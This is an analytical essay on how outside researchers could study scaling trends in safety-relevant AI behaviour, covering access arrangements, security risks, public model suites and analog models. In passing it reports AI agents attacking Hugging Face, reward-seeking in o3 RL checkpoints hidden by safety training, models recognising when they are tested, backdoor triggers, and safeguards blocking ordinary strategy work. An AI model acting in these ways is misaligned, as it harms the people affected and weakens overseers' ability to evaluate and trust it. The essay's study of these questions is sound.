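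Staff time is harder to estimate. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the incident. Reuters reports that they spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. A study of a few frozen models through an API should need less supervision than an incident investigation, but staff still have to set up the models, check what they reveal and negotiate the contract.

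Belfield considers the burden of sharing information small, since a company already holds most of what it would share and the paperwork would cost a fraction of the training run. He also expects no problem under competition law if companies share sensitive information publicly or with governments rather than privately with selected competitors. His argument covers documents but not the cost of keeping models running. *Model access for third-parties* suggests that outside groups could cover that cost with philanthropic money if developers charged no markup. One commenter there expects the engineering to get cheaper too, because developers will come to trust their own employees less and build secure interfaces for them anyway.

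Donors can pay for hardware and lawyers, but they can't as easily make up for the time of engineers who would otherwise be working on the next model. Cost is a weak objection to sharing a sweep that already exists, but a reasonable one when outsiders ask a developer to train a new sweep for them.

### Embedded staff and the talks over publication

An embedded assessor could learn about a training method in one conversation and later describe it to a rival. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about this, citing two unnamed people familiar with the companies' talks with evaluators. One of them said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

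Such a ban would hurt a field with few experienced assessors. It would also undermine one of Apollo Research's reasons for involving outsiders, that they can build up expertise across several developers. Trend researchers can mostly avoid the problem, because someone who queries five models remotely learns how they behave but very little about how the developer made them. An assessor who inspects training data or talks to staff does pose the risk, and a confidentiality agreement provides a penalty only for leaks that somebody can prove.

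The same talks covered who controls what evaluators publish. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence a few days later. According to Reuters' two sources, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. One of the sources said Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have softened by 8 October.

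Anthropic and OpenAI both gave a different account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports, but that it redacts confidential information as standard practice and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that lets a developer stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information.

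Developers cannot always protect secrets without hiding safety information. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. For a trend study, the least harmful redaction is each model's absolute compute, since removing it leaves the slope intact. Giving the developer a right to approve the report is much worse. If researchers find that two behaviours become more common with scale and two stay flat, and the developer approves only the two flat results, every published number will be correct but readers will be misled about how scale affects safety.

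Developers and outside researchers could agree before testing on which numbers to withhold, and leave decisions about everything else to the researchers. This is compatible with OpenAI's statement that companies and assessors should settle scope and access in advance. Even with such an agreement, evaluators would depend on the developer for their next round of access. METR and Redwood stood by their report on the Hugging Face attack but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders had influenced how they drafted and redacted it.

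### Theft of a model's weights

A model's parameters, also called its weights, are in effect the product. Anyone who has them can run the model without paying and can train away its safeguards. Developers can point to the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. Meta distributed it to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the complete weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

Meta had given the researchers the file itself, whereas under structured access the weights stay on the developer's machines. To assess how much the type of access matters, Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, held three workshops with evaluators, security specialists and developers, and rated how much each type contributes to each risk. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means the access makes the attack meaningfully easier, and "low" means it contributes only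 a little or indirectly. "Capability reconstruction" means an attacker learns enough about the training process to build a similar model. Some of their ratings are shown here.

| Type of access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Reading a model's internals | High | Medium | Medium | High |
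| Changing a model's internals | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues describe these ratings as indicative, and Google supported the project, so the ratings are informed opinion rather than measurements of how often things go wrong. Queries get a medium rating for theft because of distillation, not because they expose the weights. Evaluation results get a higher rating than queries for capability reconstruction because they reveal a developer's "development trajectory". Likewise, the table of scores from a size sweep is more sensitive than the conversations.

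Structured access still increases the risk of theft somewhat. To serve twenty old snapshots, a developer has to move twenty sets of weights out of storage and onto machines that outsiders can reach over a network. Hurel and colleagues suggest secure hardware enclaves, session logs, credentials that expire automatically and environments that do not allow exports. RUSI's summary of *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation. A pre-release test clearly counts as safety-critical, but an advocate of trend research would have to show that a study of old or small models does too.

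### Models that don't refuse

A model that has not been through safety training may answer questions about weapons or help a criminal break into a network. Securing the weights does not prevent this, because the danger comes from the model's answers to authorized users. This risk is probably the developers' best security argument against sharing helpful-only models and late RL snapshots of a flagship.

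One reply is that regulators already expect some of this sharing. Hurel and colleagues note that signatories to the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to giving independent evaluators access to model versions without safeguards where appropriate. OpenAI also vets cybersecurity researchers for access to more permissive models. In the United States, however, a participant in the discussion of *Model access for third-parties* said in mid-2026 that sharing an unreleased model might now require government approval, in which case the developer could not decide alone.

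The danger also depends on which model is shared. A small model from a size sweep may not be capable enough to help with a difficult attack, even if it never refuses. A base model is awkward to use because it does not reliably follow instructions. A helpful-only version of a flagship model is more dangerous because it is capable and follows even harmful instructions.

Many trend studies don't need dangerous answers, so a developer can use a separate filter to block text about weapons or hacking while leaving the model unchanged. But filters can also block harmless text. A researcher at Forethought, which studies the long-term effects of AI, reported that Claude Fable's safeguards had blocked ordinary strategy work reasonably often over about five days. If a filter blocks more of the larger models' answers than of the smaller ones', the remaining conversations are no longer comparable, and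 the slope is biased. The developer should at least tell researchers how many answers it blocked for each model.

Filters and vetting can make the risk acceptable for small models and most base models. They are less convincing for a current flagship model without safety training, because the filter has to block some of the questions researchers most want to ask.

### When the evaluator is the weak point

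Attackers may find it easier to break into a small nonprofit than into a large AI company. Hurel and colleagues describe a case from August 2025 in which hackers stole access tokens, which work like passwords, from a chatbot service run by Salesloft. They used the tokens to take large volumes of data from the service's business customers. In another case, a contractor had left a folder of instructions for fine-tuning Anthropic's models open to anyone. Neither incident involved a safety evaluator, but an evaluator could make the same mistakes.

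A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* argued that actual risk need not rise much if far fewer outsiders than employees have access, say a fifth as many. But headcount may be the wrong measure, because a developer's employees work behind one set of defences and each outside organisation has its own. If five organisations each have an independent 2% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is about 10%.

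The harm from a theft depends on what the thief gets. A stolen key to a research API might give access to five small models and 5,000 further queries before it expires. A stolen laptop might hold training data or months of transcripts. Hurel and colleagues propose that evaluators pass a security assessment before they receive access, use hardware keys and follow agreed rules for storing transcripts. These measures seem sufficient for sampling from the models in a sweep. For training data, working at the developer's offices is safer still, although researchers may learn more about the training recipe there than they would remotely.

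### What each safeguard costs a trend study

Most of these protections leave a slope measurable, but they take different things away from the study.

| Safeguard | Objection it mainly meets | What a trend study loses |
|---|---|---|
| Relative compute only | Scaling curves as trade secrets | Comparisons between developers at equal compute |
| Secret rescaling of compute | The same, including the steepness of the curve | The slope per tenfold increase, and any check against public models |
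| Text without probabilities | Leakage of model details | Rare behaviours, unless the sample is very large |
| Vetted users | Distillation by impostors, malicious use | New entrants and independent replication |
| On-site work | Theft of weights, weak outside systems | Speed, researchers' own tools, large follow-up studies |
| Delayed access to superseded models | Most commercial objections, and dangerous use if public models have caught up | Confidence that the trend applies to the current recipe |

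Vetting researchers can make their results harder to check. If only two groups may use a sweep, a third group that doubts their result can't rerun the tests. The developer could reduce the problem by keeping the models available to later applicants, but that increases the cost of serving them.

Delaying release is the most versatile safeguard on the list because a secret loses value as rivals catch up. Researchers who study trends could still compare the slope of a two-year-old sweep with that of public models from the same period. But they could not tell from the old sweep how much the slope has changed under the current training recipe.

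### Ranking the models by risk

Hurel and colleagues rate types of access rather than types of model, so their ratings do not show which of the disputed models is riskiest to share. If outsiders can send queries but never receive weights, the objections above suggest the following order of risk.

| Kind of model | Commercial risk | Security risk |
|---|---|---|
| Size sweep | Highest with labelled compute; below a checkpoint series with relative compute and no flagship | Lowest without the flagship |
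| Checkpoint series of a current flagship | Second, or highest if the sweep's compute is hidden | Second, or joint highest if it includes snapshots from before safety training |
| Single pre-safety-training version of a current flagship | Lowest | Highest |

If each model in a size sweep is labelled with its training compute, a rival can see how efficient the developer's training recipe is. A checkpoint series shows how much each stage of training added, which may help a rival decide where to spend its own money. The late checkpoints are also good enough to be worth distilling. A single model from before safety training is valuable for distillation too, but it is only one data point and reveals little about how the developer reached it.

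The security risk of sharing a model depends mostly on whether it is both capable and will comply with harmful requests. A helpful-only version of a flagship model is the most dangerous, followed by a late RL snapshot and then a base model. A checkpoint series that covers the RL stage contains the same dangerous snapshots and gives the developer more of them to protect. The smaller models in a sweep are less dangerous because criminals can already download or buy models of similar ability.

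A sweep built with a superseded recipe, with relative compute and without the flagship, would therefore be low on both scales.

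## The case for relying on public models

Some researchers would rather not depend on a developer's permission. Thousands of language models are free to download, and anyone can run them, alter them and publish the results without a company's approval. On this view, outsiders who want to know how safety-relevant behaviour changes with scale should put most of their effort into public models, even though the most capable models are closed.

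In *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), Ai2, a nonprofit institute in Seattle that builds public language models, argues that people should be able to examine the evidence for a safety claim themselves. For that they need a model's training data, code and checkpoints as well as its answers. Ai2 cites a study by Arb Research and several universities, which used the data and checkpoints of an Ai2 model to show that paraphrased benchmark questions in training data can make progress look greater than it is. Outsiders could hardly have shown this with a closed model, because they cannot search its training data.

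Results from public models are also easier to repeat. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of post-training (everything that follows pretraining), gives a digital fingerprint for each public model file it used, and anyone can download the same files without applying for access. Closed models eventually become unavailable. Anthropic guarantees access to Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, only until 9 November 2027, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Governments can end access sooner. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* reports that a US export-control order forced Anthropic to take two earlier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, fully offline.

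When a model's training data and code are public, outsiders can also change how it learns. If they suspect that a model recognises tests because its training data included published safety tests, they can remove those documents, train the model again and see whether the behaviour goes away. Someone who can only query a closed size sweep might see the behaviour rise with scale, but could not test whether the published tests caused it.

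### Suites with public checkpoints

Developers of open-weight models usually release little beyond the parameters, while developers of fully open models also release the training data, the code and checkpoints saved during training. Few groups release all of this, because doing so is expensive and shows competitors how the model was built.

*Pythia* (Biderman and colleagues, 2023) was the first widely used suite of this kind, with models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters built for studying how models change with training and scale. Researchers still use it, but it is dated. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which models acquire skills, left out the Pythia models below 410 million parameters because they performed too poorly.

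*DataDecide* (2025) varies the training data as well as the size. It covers 25 collections of text and 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds, and includes more than 30,000 checkpoints. Runs with different seeds use the same recipe but different random numbers, so comparing them shows how much of a result is due to chance. The suite was designed to test whether results from small models can predict which data will work best for larger ones. Some benchmarks took little compute to predict, while SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, was difficult to predict at every scale. The behaviours that safety researchers study will probably also vary in how easy they are to predict.

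The closest public equivalent to a developer's size sweep is Delphi, which the open project Marin released in May 2026. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description of one of the models, describes a suite that follows one recipe from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, a more than 10,000-fold range. The suite includes several seeds at the larger sizes and snapshots taken during training. All of the models are base models, so a researcher who wants to study finished assistants would first have to put each one through the same post-training, which anyone with enough computing power is free to do.

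Ai2's OLMo releases include post-trained models. *OLMo 2* describes a 32-billion-parameter model that scales up the recipe for the 7-billion and 13-billion ones, and there is also a 1-billion version. *Olmo 3* (2025), the newest family with more than one size, offers data, code and checkpoints from every stage of training, but only at 7 and 32 billion parameters. If both models were trained on the same amount of text, their training compute differs less than fivefold, and a behaviour that rises 5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute would differ by only about 3 points between them. Ai2 has since released Olmo Hybrid, a single 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, which does not extend the size range.

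Far fewer public checkpoints exist from post-training than from pretraining. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used every public checkpoint of the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B, a total of six plus the final model. Even for pretraining, researchers have little choice of models. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used the base version of OLMo 2 7B because the team knew of no better model under 10 billion parameters with enough checkpoints.

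### Open-weight families

Open-weight families reach larger sizes but rarely include snapshots. The American company Arcee is a partial exception. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) explains that Arcee built the two smaller models in its Trinity family partly to test the recipe for the largest. Arcee also released a snapshot of the 400-billion-parameter model from before instruction tuning and RL, according to VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made, open source Trinity Large and 10T-checkpoint offer rare look*. Anyone can therefore download a fairly large model from before safety training, one of the kinds that closed developers are most reluctant to share.

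The table compares the main suites and some widely studied families. Where a developer gives no figure for compute, the table uses a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its parts, they are a small fraction of the total.

| Models | Size range (total parameters) | Public checkpoints | Base versions | Largest training compute (FLOP) |
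|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 70 million to 12 billion | Many, from the first step | All | 2 × 10^22 |
| DataDecide (2025) | 4 million to 1 billion | Over 30,000 in total | All | 6 × 10^20 |
| Delphi (2026) | Up to 25 billion | Yes | All | 1 × 10^23 |
| OLMo 2 (2024–25) | 1 to 32 billion | Many from pretraining, few from later | All | 1 × 10^24 |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 (2025) | 7 and 32 billion | From every stage | All | 1 × 10^24 |
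| Arcee Trinity (2026) | 6 to 400 billion | One raw snapshot of the largest | All | 1 × 10^24 |
| Qwen 3 (2025) | 0.6 to 235 billion | None | Most | 7 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 8 to 405 billion | None | All | 4 × 10^25 |

In some families in the table, the models differ in more than size. Alibaba, for example, trained the smaller Qwen 3 models partly on the answers of larger ones, so the small models' behaviour reflects those larger models as well as their own size.

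### Pooling models from different families

No single public model family has both a wide range of sizes and a modern training recipe, so researchers would like to combine families. But different families get different results from the same compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) proposes a way to account for this without training new models.

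"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" uses the scores of about 100 public models on a set of standard benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the scores overlap heavily. The paper applies principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to reduce each model's scores to a few capability measures. These measures are weighted combinations of the scores that capture most of the differences between models.

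Within one family, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Each family has its own line, because some recipes turn compute into capability more efficiently:

capability = a + b × log10(training compute), with a and b specific to the family

The last step relates the behaviour of interest to capability instead of compute, using all the families at once. Because a rate can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, the relationship is an S-shaped curve:

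log(rate ÷ (1 − rate)) = α + β × capability

Suppose there is one capability measure, α is −3 and β is 1. The curve gives a rate of 12% at a capability of 1, 27% at 2 and 50% at 3. Family X reaches a capability of 1 with 10^23 FLOP, while family Y, which has a better recipe, needs only 10^22.5. In both families, capability rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in compute. If a researcher plots the rates against capability rather than compute, the two families fall on one curve instead of two, so models from both can help to estimate it. A family X model at 10^25 FLOP would have a capability of 3, so its forecast rate is 50%.

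This approach has a large practical advantage for closed models, because an outsider can run the benchmarks on a flagship model through its API and place it on the capability axis without knowing how much compute went into it.

Ruan and colleagues found that several abilities that seem to appear suddenly in large models follow smooth S-shaped curves, which they could predict from smaller models. They also used simpler, non-agentic benchmarks to predict how well GPT-4 and similar models would perform as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Marin used a related method in 2026 to forecast Delphi's benchmark results. Marin used a larger Delphi model's compute to predict how much probability the model would assign to correct answers, then converted that into accuracy with a curve fitted to other developers' models.

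These tests concerned capabilities. For safety-relevant behaviour, pooling needs the further assumption that a recipe affects the behaviour only by making the model more or less capable, or at least that any other effects are unrelated to capability. Developers don't usually train models to be worse at mathematics than they could be, but they do train them directly to refuse requests and to behave well. A more realistic equation has an extra term:

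log(rate ÷ (1 − rate)) = α + β × capability + direct effect of the recipe

If the direct effects vary at random between families, a large pool of models averages them out. But newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more RL and more elaborate safety training. Pooling would then attribute some of the effect of that training to capability, and adding more models of the same kind would not correct the error. The error could be large, because in a study of 37 open models by Nayan and colleagues, instruction tuning changed some models' ability to recognise tests more than a hundredfold difference in size would be expected to.

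Evaluation awareness would be a good first test. The studies with conflicting findings on whether it follows a power law plotted their results against model size. Plotting the same results against capability would take little work and would show whether the model families that deviated from the power law then fit it.

### The gap in scale

The largest fully open training run is probably Marin's newest. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the model finished pretraining on 5 November 2026, after 18 trillion tokens. It has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active, so its training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, a closed flagship model from 2025. That is about 200 times as much compute as Marin used and 5,000 times as much as the largest Delphi model used.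 Llama 3.1 used about a thirteenth as much as Grok 4, but it dates from 2024 and comes in only three sizes.

Advocates of public models can reply that trends in small models sometimes hold at much larger scales. Before Marin trained its largest Delphi model, it published a forecast of the model's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The forecast was based on runs that used 300 times less compute, and it was accurate to within 0.2%. But loss changes more smoothly with scale than almost anything else measured in a language model. Marin also notes that its models trained with less than about 10^21 FLOP stay near chance on benchmark accuracy, even while the underlying probabilities improve. A researcher who counts how often small models do something dangerous could likewise see no change and wrongly conclude that there is no trend.

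Compute is an imperfect measure of the gap, because a better training recipe can make up for some of a shortfall in compute. Open-weight models are closer to the frontier in ability than fully open ones. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) estimates that Snowball, a 67-billion-parameter Marin model, is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. The strongest closed models are more capable still, and even companies known for open weights can keep their best work private. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in November 2026 only through an API.

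### Different reinforcement learning

Even with more pretraining, public models would still differ from closed flagships in some respects. Feuer writes that very little high-quality RL data is public, that open-source RL software is less mature than what leading companies use, and that some newer companies make up for the shortage of data by buying private datasets from brokers. The tasks in those datasets, and the ways a model can cheat on them, may strongly influence how the model behaves.

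For its public model Olmo 3.1, Ai2 extended an earlier RL run by 21 days on 224 GPUs, according to Data Phoenix's *Ai2's OLMo 3.1*. If those were Nvidia H100s running at their theoretical peak throughout, the extension would have used about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, and the real figure must be well below that. The model's score on an instruction-following test still rose by more than 20 points, with no change in size. If three more weeks of RL can change a capability that much, they might also change a safety-relevant behaviour. OpenAI has not published how much compute it used on RL for o3, so outsiders cannot tell how far a public run falls short of it.

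Public models allow cleaner experiments on RL. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* describes versions called RL Zero, which Ai2 made by applying RL directly to the base model so that researchers could study RL's effects in isolation. Researchers can use these versions to learn how RL can produce a behaviour in principle, but not to determine which behaviours a company's private RL tasks produced.

### Shared data and ancestry

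A pool of 100 public models contains fewer than 100 independent observations, because some models share components or are built from one another. Delphi uses Alibaba's Qwen 3 architecture, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) from Meta's Llama 3, and a public collection of web text from Nvidia. One version of Tülu 3, an Ai2 model, is Llama 3.1 with different post-training. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling*, the American company Thinking Machines used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the training data for its model Inkling. The coding company Cursor built its model on Kimi K2.5.

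Distillation from another developer's model is the most serious form of this problem for trend research. Interconnects notes that Ai2 trained the assistant and reasoning versions of Olmo 3 partly on answers from leading open and closed models. Suppose five model families are trained on answers from the same model, and those answers often include a comment that it is probably being tested. All five families may start producing similar comments, and a researcher who treats them as independent evidence will be far too confident about the effects of scale.

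### Who pays for open models

Researchers can use public models without asking permission, but they depend on others continuing to train such models. Marin's largest run depended on computing power donated by the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation (Open Athena, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026), and Hall (*Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, 2026) counts ten full-time staff on the project.

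Ai2's position is less secure. At least ten of its former staff have joined Microsoft, including the core of the OLMo team, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team*. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reports that people familiar with Ai2's finances expect its main funder to favour practical applications over open foundation models in future. The funder said that Ai2's mission was unchanged. Ai2 is still working in the field, and released new software for training large mixture-of-experts models in October 2026. Existing suites will remain available, but they will become less and less like current flagship models unless somebody replaces them.

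### Questions that only a closed model can answer

An advocate of public models can think they are the best place to develop tests, find mechanisms and check other people's results, and still accept that they can't settle some questions about one company's training run. For example, the released o3 scored lower on reward-seeking than two of its RL checkpoints. Experiments on Olmo could show that safety training can hide such a tendency without removing it, but not whether it did so in o3. Investigating an incident under METR's framework also involves checking whether particular RL runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and no public model went through those runs.

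For a related reason, researchers can't use public models to measure the effect of scale within a closed recipe. The invented flagships A and B differ by 15 percentage points. If a public suite shows a slope of 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, a researcher might apply that slope and attribute the other 10 points to the new recipe. But if the slope within the closed recipe is really 12, the recipe contributed only 3 points, and the forecast for the next model is too low. To find the real slope, somebody has to measure models of several sizes trained with that recipe, or the developer has to release a convincing public stand-in for them.

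## Releasing small stand-ins or running outside tests in-house

Two compromises would give outsiders some evidence about a closed training recipe without letting them use a developer's internal models. The developer could release a small model that resembles its flagship, or it could run tests written by outsiders on its internal models and share only the scores with them.

### The analog-model proposal

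*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS by four employees of the company Martian, contains the fullest proposal for releasing small stand-ins. The proposal would legally require any developer that releases a frontier model to also release an analog model, with 0.5% to 5% of the flagship's parameters, within one to three months. The developer would train the analog on the same data, with the same objectives and a closely matching architecture, and then distill the flagship into it.

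Anyone could download the analog under a permissive licence, along with a general description of the data and enough documentation to reproduce the training. The delay would give the developer time to check that the analog does not make misuse easier. The scheme would be voluntary in its first year, and after that regulators could fine developers or suspend their releases. The wide size range is meant to hide the flagship's size, since an analog with 8 billion parameters could belong to a flagship with anywhere from 160 billion to 1.6 trillion.

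Upadhyay and colleagues point to Meta's LLaMA models as a natural experiment, counting more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used LLaMA derivatives for safety work. But Meta released its main models, not small copies of a closed one. LLaMA's popularity is evidence that researchers want open weights, but it provides little evidence about whether their results would hold for a closed flagship model.

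### What an analog would cost

The estimate for an analog with 8 billion parameters is $92,759. Training it from scratch accounts for $70,053, the price of 5,700 hours on a GPU (the type of chip used for training) at Amazon's list rate. Distillation adds $12,290, safety training $8,603 and three years of hosting $1,813. Upadhyay and colleagues put the total at about 0.1% of the cost of training a flagship model, or 0.2% including staff.

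The figure for training is far too low if the analog has to be trained on as much data as its flagship. If the GPUs are Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, 5,700 hours provide about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model on roughly 170 billion tokens. Marin trained its 535-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens. Training the analog on that much text would take about 600,000 GPU-hours and cost $7.4 million at the same hourly price.

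A model with 1% of the active parameters, trained on the same text, needs about 1% of the compute. For a flagship whose pretraining cost $500 million, the analog would cost between $2.5 million and $25 million, before any RL. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the analog can share data and infrastructure with the main run. Sharing them would save staff time but not GPU time.

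Large developers pay less than Amazon's list price, and a few million dollars is still a small part of a flagship model's budget. The estimate is wrong by a factor of perhaps 80, but cost alone is a poor reason to reject the proposal.

### Moving interventions between models

The proposal depends on the claim that safety methods developed on small models also work on much larger ones. Most of the direct evidence concerns steering vectors. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations as it runs, to make some behaviour more or less likely. Models of different sizes usually have activations of different lengths, so researchers need to translate the vector before using it in another model.

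According to Upadhyay and colleagues, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) started with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had a planted back door, so a trigger in the prompt made it misbehave. They found a vector that almost always stopped the trigger from working, and used a small neural network to translate it for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to below 5% in both, within two percentage points of the result with vectors made for those models. Across seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), translated vectors typically came within 5% to 10% of those made for the target model. Oozeer is also an author of the analog-model paper, so this is not an independent account.

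*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler translation. A language model stores a list of numbers for each token, which it uses to score that token as a possible next one. Lee and colleagues sampled 100,000 tokens and found the linear transformation that best converts one model's lists into another's. They then applied the same transformation to steering vectors.

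Vectors translated from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters could steer the 8-billion-parameter model on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and willingness to let people change its goals. Each test question had two possible answers, such as taking a million dollars today or a billion dollars in a year, and the researchers measured how likely the model was to choose each. In most cases the translated vectors had much the same effect as the larger model's own vectors. The method also reduced toxic text in GPT-2 models.

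Upadhyay and colleagues overstate what this experiment shows. They write that the method can translate "any steering vector" and cite similarities between models of up to 70 billion parameters. But Lee and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter model only to compare vocabulary lists and did not steer it. Gemma 2, one of the three model families they compared, showed low similarity between sizes, and they did not try to move vectors between Gemma 2 models.

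In both experiments the source model was also large relative to the target. The smallest ratio in the Llama tests was one to eight, whereas an analog would be between a twentieth and a two-hundredth of its flagship's size. *VERS* (2026), which comes much closer to that range, reports moving a steering direction from a Qwen 3 model of 1.7 billion parameters to larger ones in the same family, up to 235 billion. At every size, the direction shortened the model's reasoning and reduced the number of paragraphs expressing doubt.

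| Experiment | Source model (parameters) | Largest target | Source as share of target | What the vector changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oozeer and colleagues | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 17% | A planted back door |
| Lee and colleagues (Llama 3) | 1 billion | 8 billion | 13% | Choices between two answers |
| *VERS* | 1.7 billion | 235 billion | 0.7% | Doubt and length in written reasoning |

This is the best evidence for the analog proposal, although the behaviour itself isn't a safety problem. The researchers also had to tune the vector's strength for each model, and to fit the translation by running the same text through both models and comparing their activations. Only the developer could do either with a closed flagship. In a more ambitious part of the experiment, the team used a tool, trained on the small model, to describe activations in words and reconstruct them from the description.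 The reconstructions captured 63% of the variation in the small model's activations, but only 33% to 39% in the larger models.

Differences in training can matter even between models of the same size. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) moved vectors that improve reasoning between models of equal size in one family. On a base model, vectors from the instruction-tuned version gave only 38% of the gain from the base model's own vectors, and vectors from a mathematics version gave 32%. An analog trained to imitate behaviour that the flagship learned through RL could have a similar problem.

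The effect of a source model's size varies across studies. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) exchanged safety vectors between Qwen 2.5 models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both became safer, and the smaller model gained more from the larger one's vector than from its own. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) used language models to steer image generators away from unsafe pictures, and found that Qwen models of 9 and 27 billion parameters worked almost equally well as sources.

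### Why transfer is not a trend

Even perfect transfer would not give a trend researcher a forecast. Suppose 5% of an analog's conversations include a statement that it is being tested, compared with 40% of its flagship's. If a vector found on the analog reduces both rates to 1%, the intervention has transferred perfectly, but nobody could have predicted the 40% from the analog. In the back-door experiment, the trigger worked nearly every time because the models had been trained to respond to it, so researchers cannot use those rates to estimate how often such behaviour arises on its own as models grow.

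Upadhyay and colleagues also argue that analogs should be informative because capabilities grow smoothly with scale. But predicting from a smooth curve requires knowing its shape, which one small model does not reveal. They concede that some behaviours might appear only at the flagship's scale, and that research on transfer is at an early stage. Analogs would probably be more useful for developing tests and interventions, which the developer could then try on the flagship, than for predicting its behaviour.

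### One distilled model or several undistilled ones

One analog and the flagship give researchers two points on the plot, which is enough to draw a line but not to check whether the relationship is linear.

Distillation makes the second point misleading as well. Take the invented flagship B, which used 10^26 FLOP and mentions a test in 25% of conversations, and suppose the true slope within its recipe is 5 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. An analog at 10^24 FLOP would have a rate of 15% if it went through B's own training. But it learns from B's answers, some of which mention tests, and that could raise its rate to 22%. The apparent slope is then 1.5 points. In general, if distillation closes a fraction k of the gap between the small model's own rate and the flagship's:

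apparent slope = (1 − k) × true slope

Here k is 0.7. Outsiders would not know k, which could differ for every behaviour and could even be negative. If the developer removed every mention of tests from the answers before training the analog, the analog's rate might fall to 3%, and the apparent slope would be 11.

Three undistilled models would be much more informative, provided that each went through the same RL and safety training as the flagship. At 0.5%, 1.6% and 5% of B's parameters, with the same training text, their rates would be about 13.5%, 16% and 18.5%. Researchers could fit a line to those rates, forecast 25% for the flagship and then test the flagship itself. If its rate were 40%, they would learn that the behaviour rises faster near the top of the range, and that they should not trust a straight line for the next model either. A fourth model would help them tell a bend in the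 curve from a chance result of one training run.

The set would still show only the effect of adding parameters, because all the models would have seen the same amount of text. The next flagship will probably have more of both. The set would cost about 7% as much as pretraining the flagship, or $35 million in the $500 million example, mostly for the largest of the three models. And because the models would be public, rivals could plot the scaling curve that developers regard as a trade secret. Developers are therefore likely to resist this version more strongly than the distilled one.

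### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Under the second compromise, developers keep all the models private and run outside researchers' tests themselves. Shevlane proposed a similar arrangement in 2022, in which researchers would submit code for developers to run. The Inverse Scaling Prize put much of the idea into practice that same year. The contest offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, and McKenzie and colleagues reported the results in *Inverse Scaling* (2023).

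Entrants could develop their tasks on public models and on OpenAI's GPT-3 series, which was available through an API. DeepMind and Anthropic then ran submitted tasks on their own private model series. DeepMind's included Gopher, which went up to 280 billion parameters, and Chinchilla. These tests let the organisers check whether a task merely exploited a quirk of the models used to develop it.

Eleven tasks won prizes, all third prizes. In one, Hindsight Neglect, a model had to say whether a bet had been worth taking, given the odds. In every worked example in the prompt, either a good bet had paid off or a bad bet had lost, and larger models were more likely to answer, wrongly, as if only the outcome mattered. Another task asked models to finish a famous saying with an unexpected word, but larger models more often gave the familiar ending.

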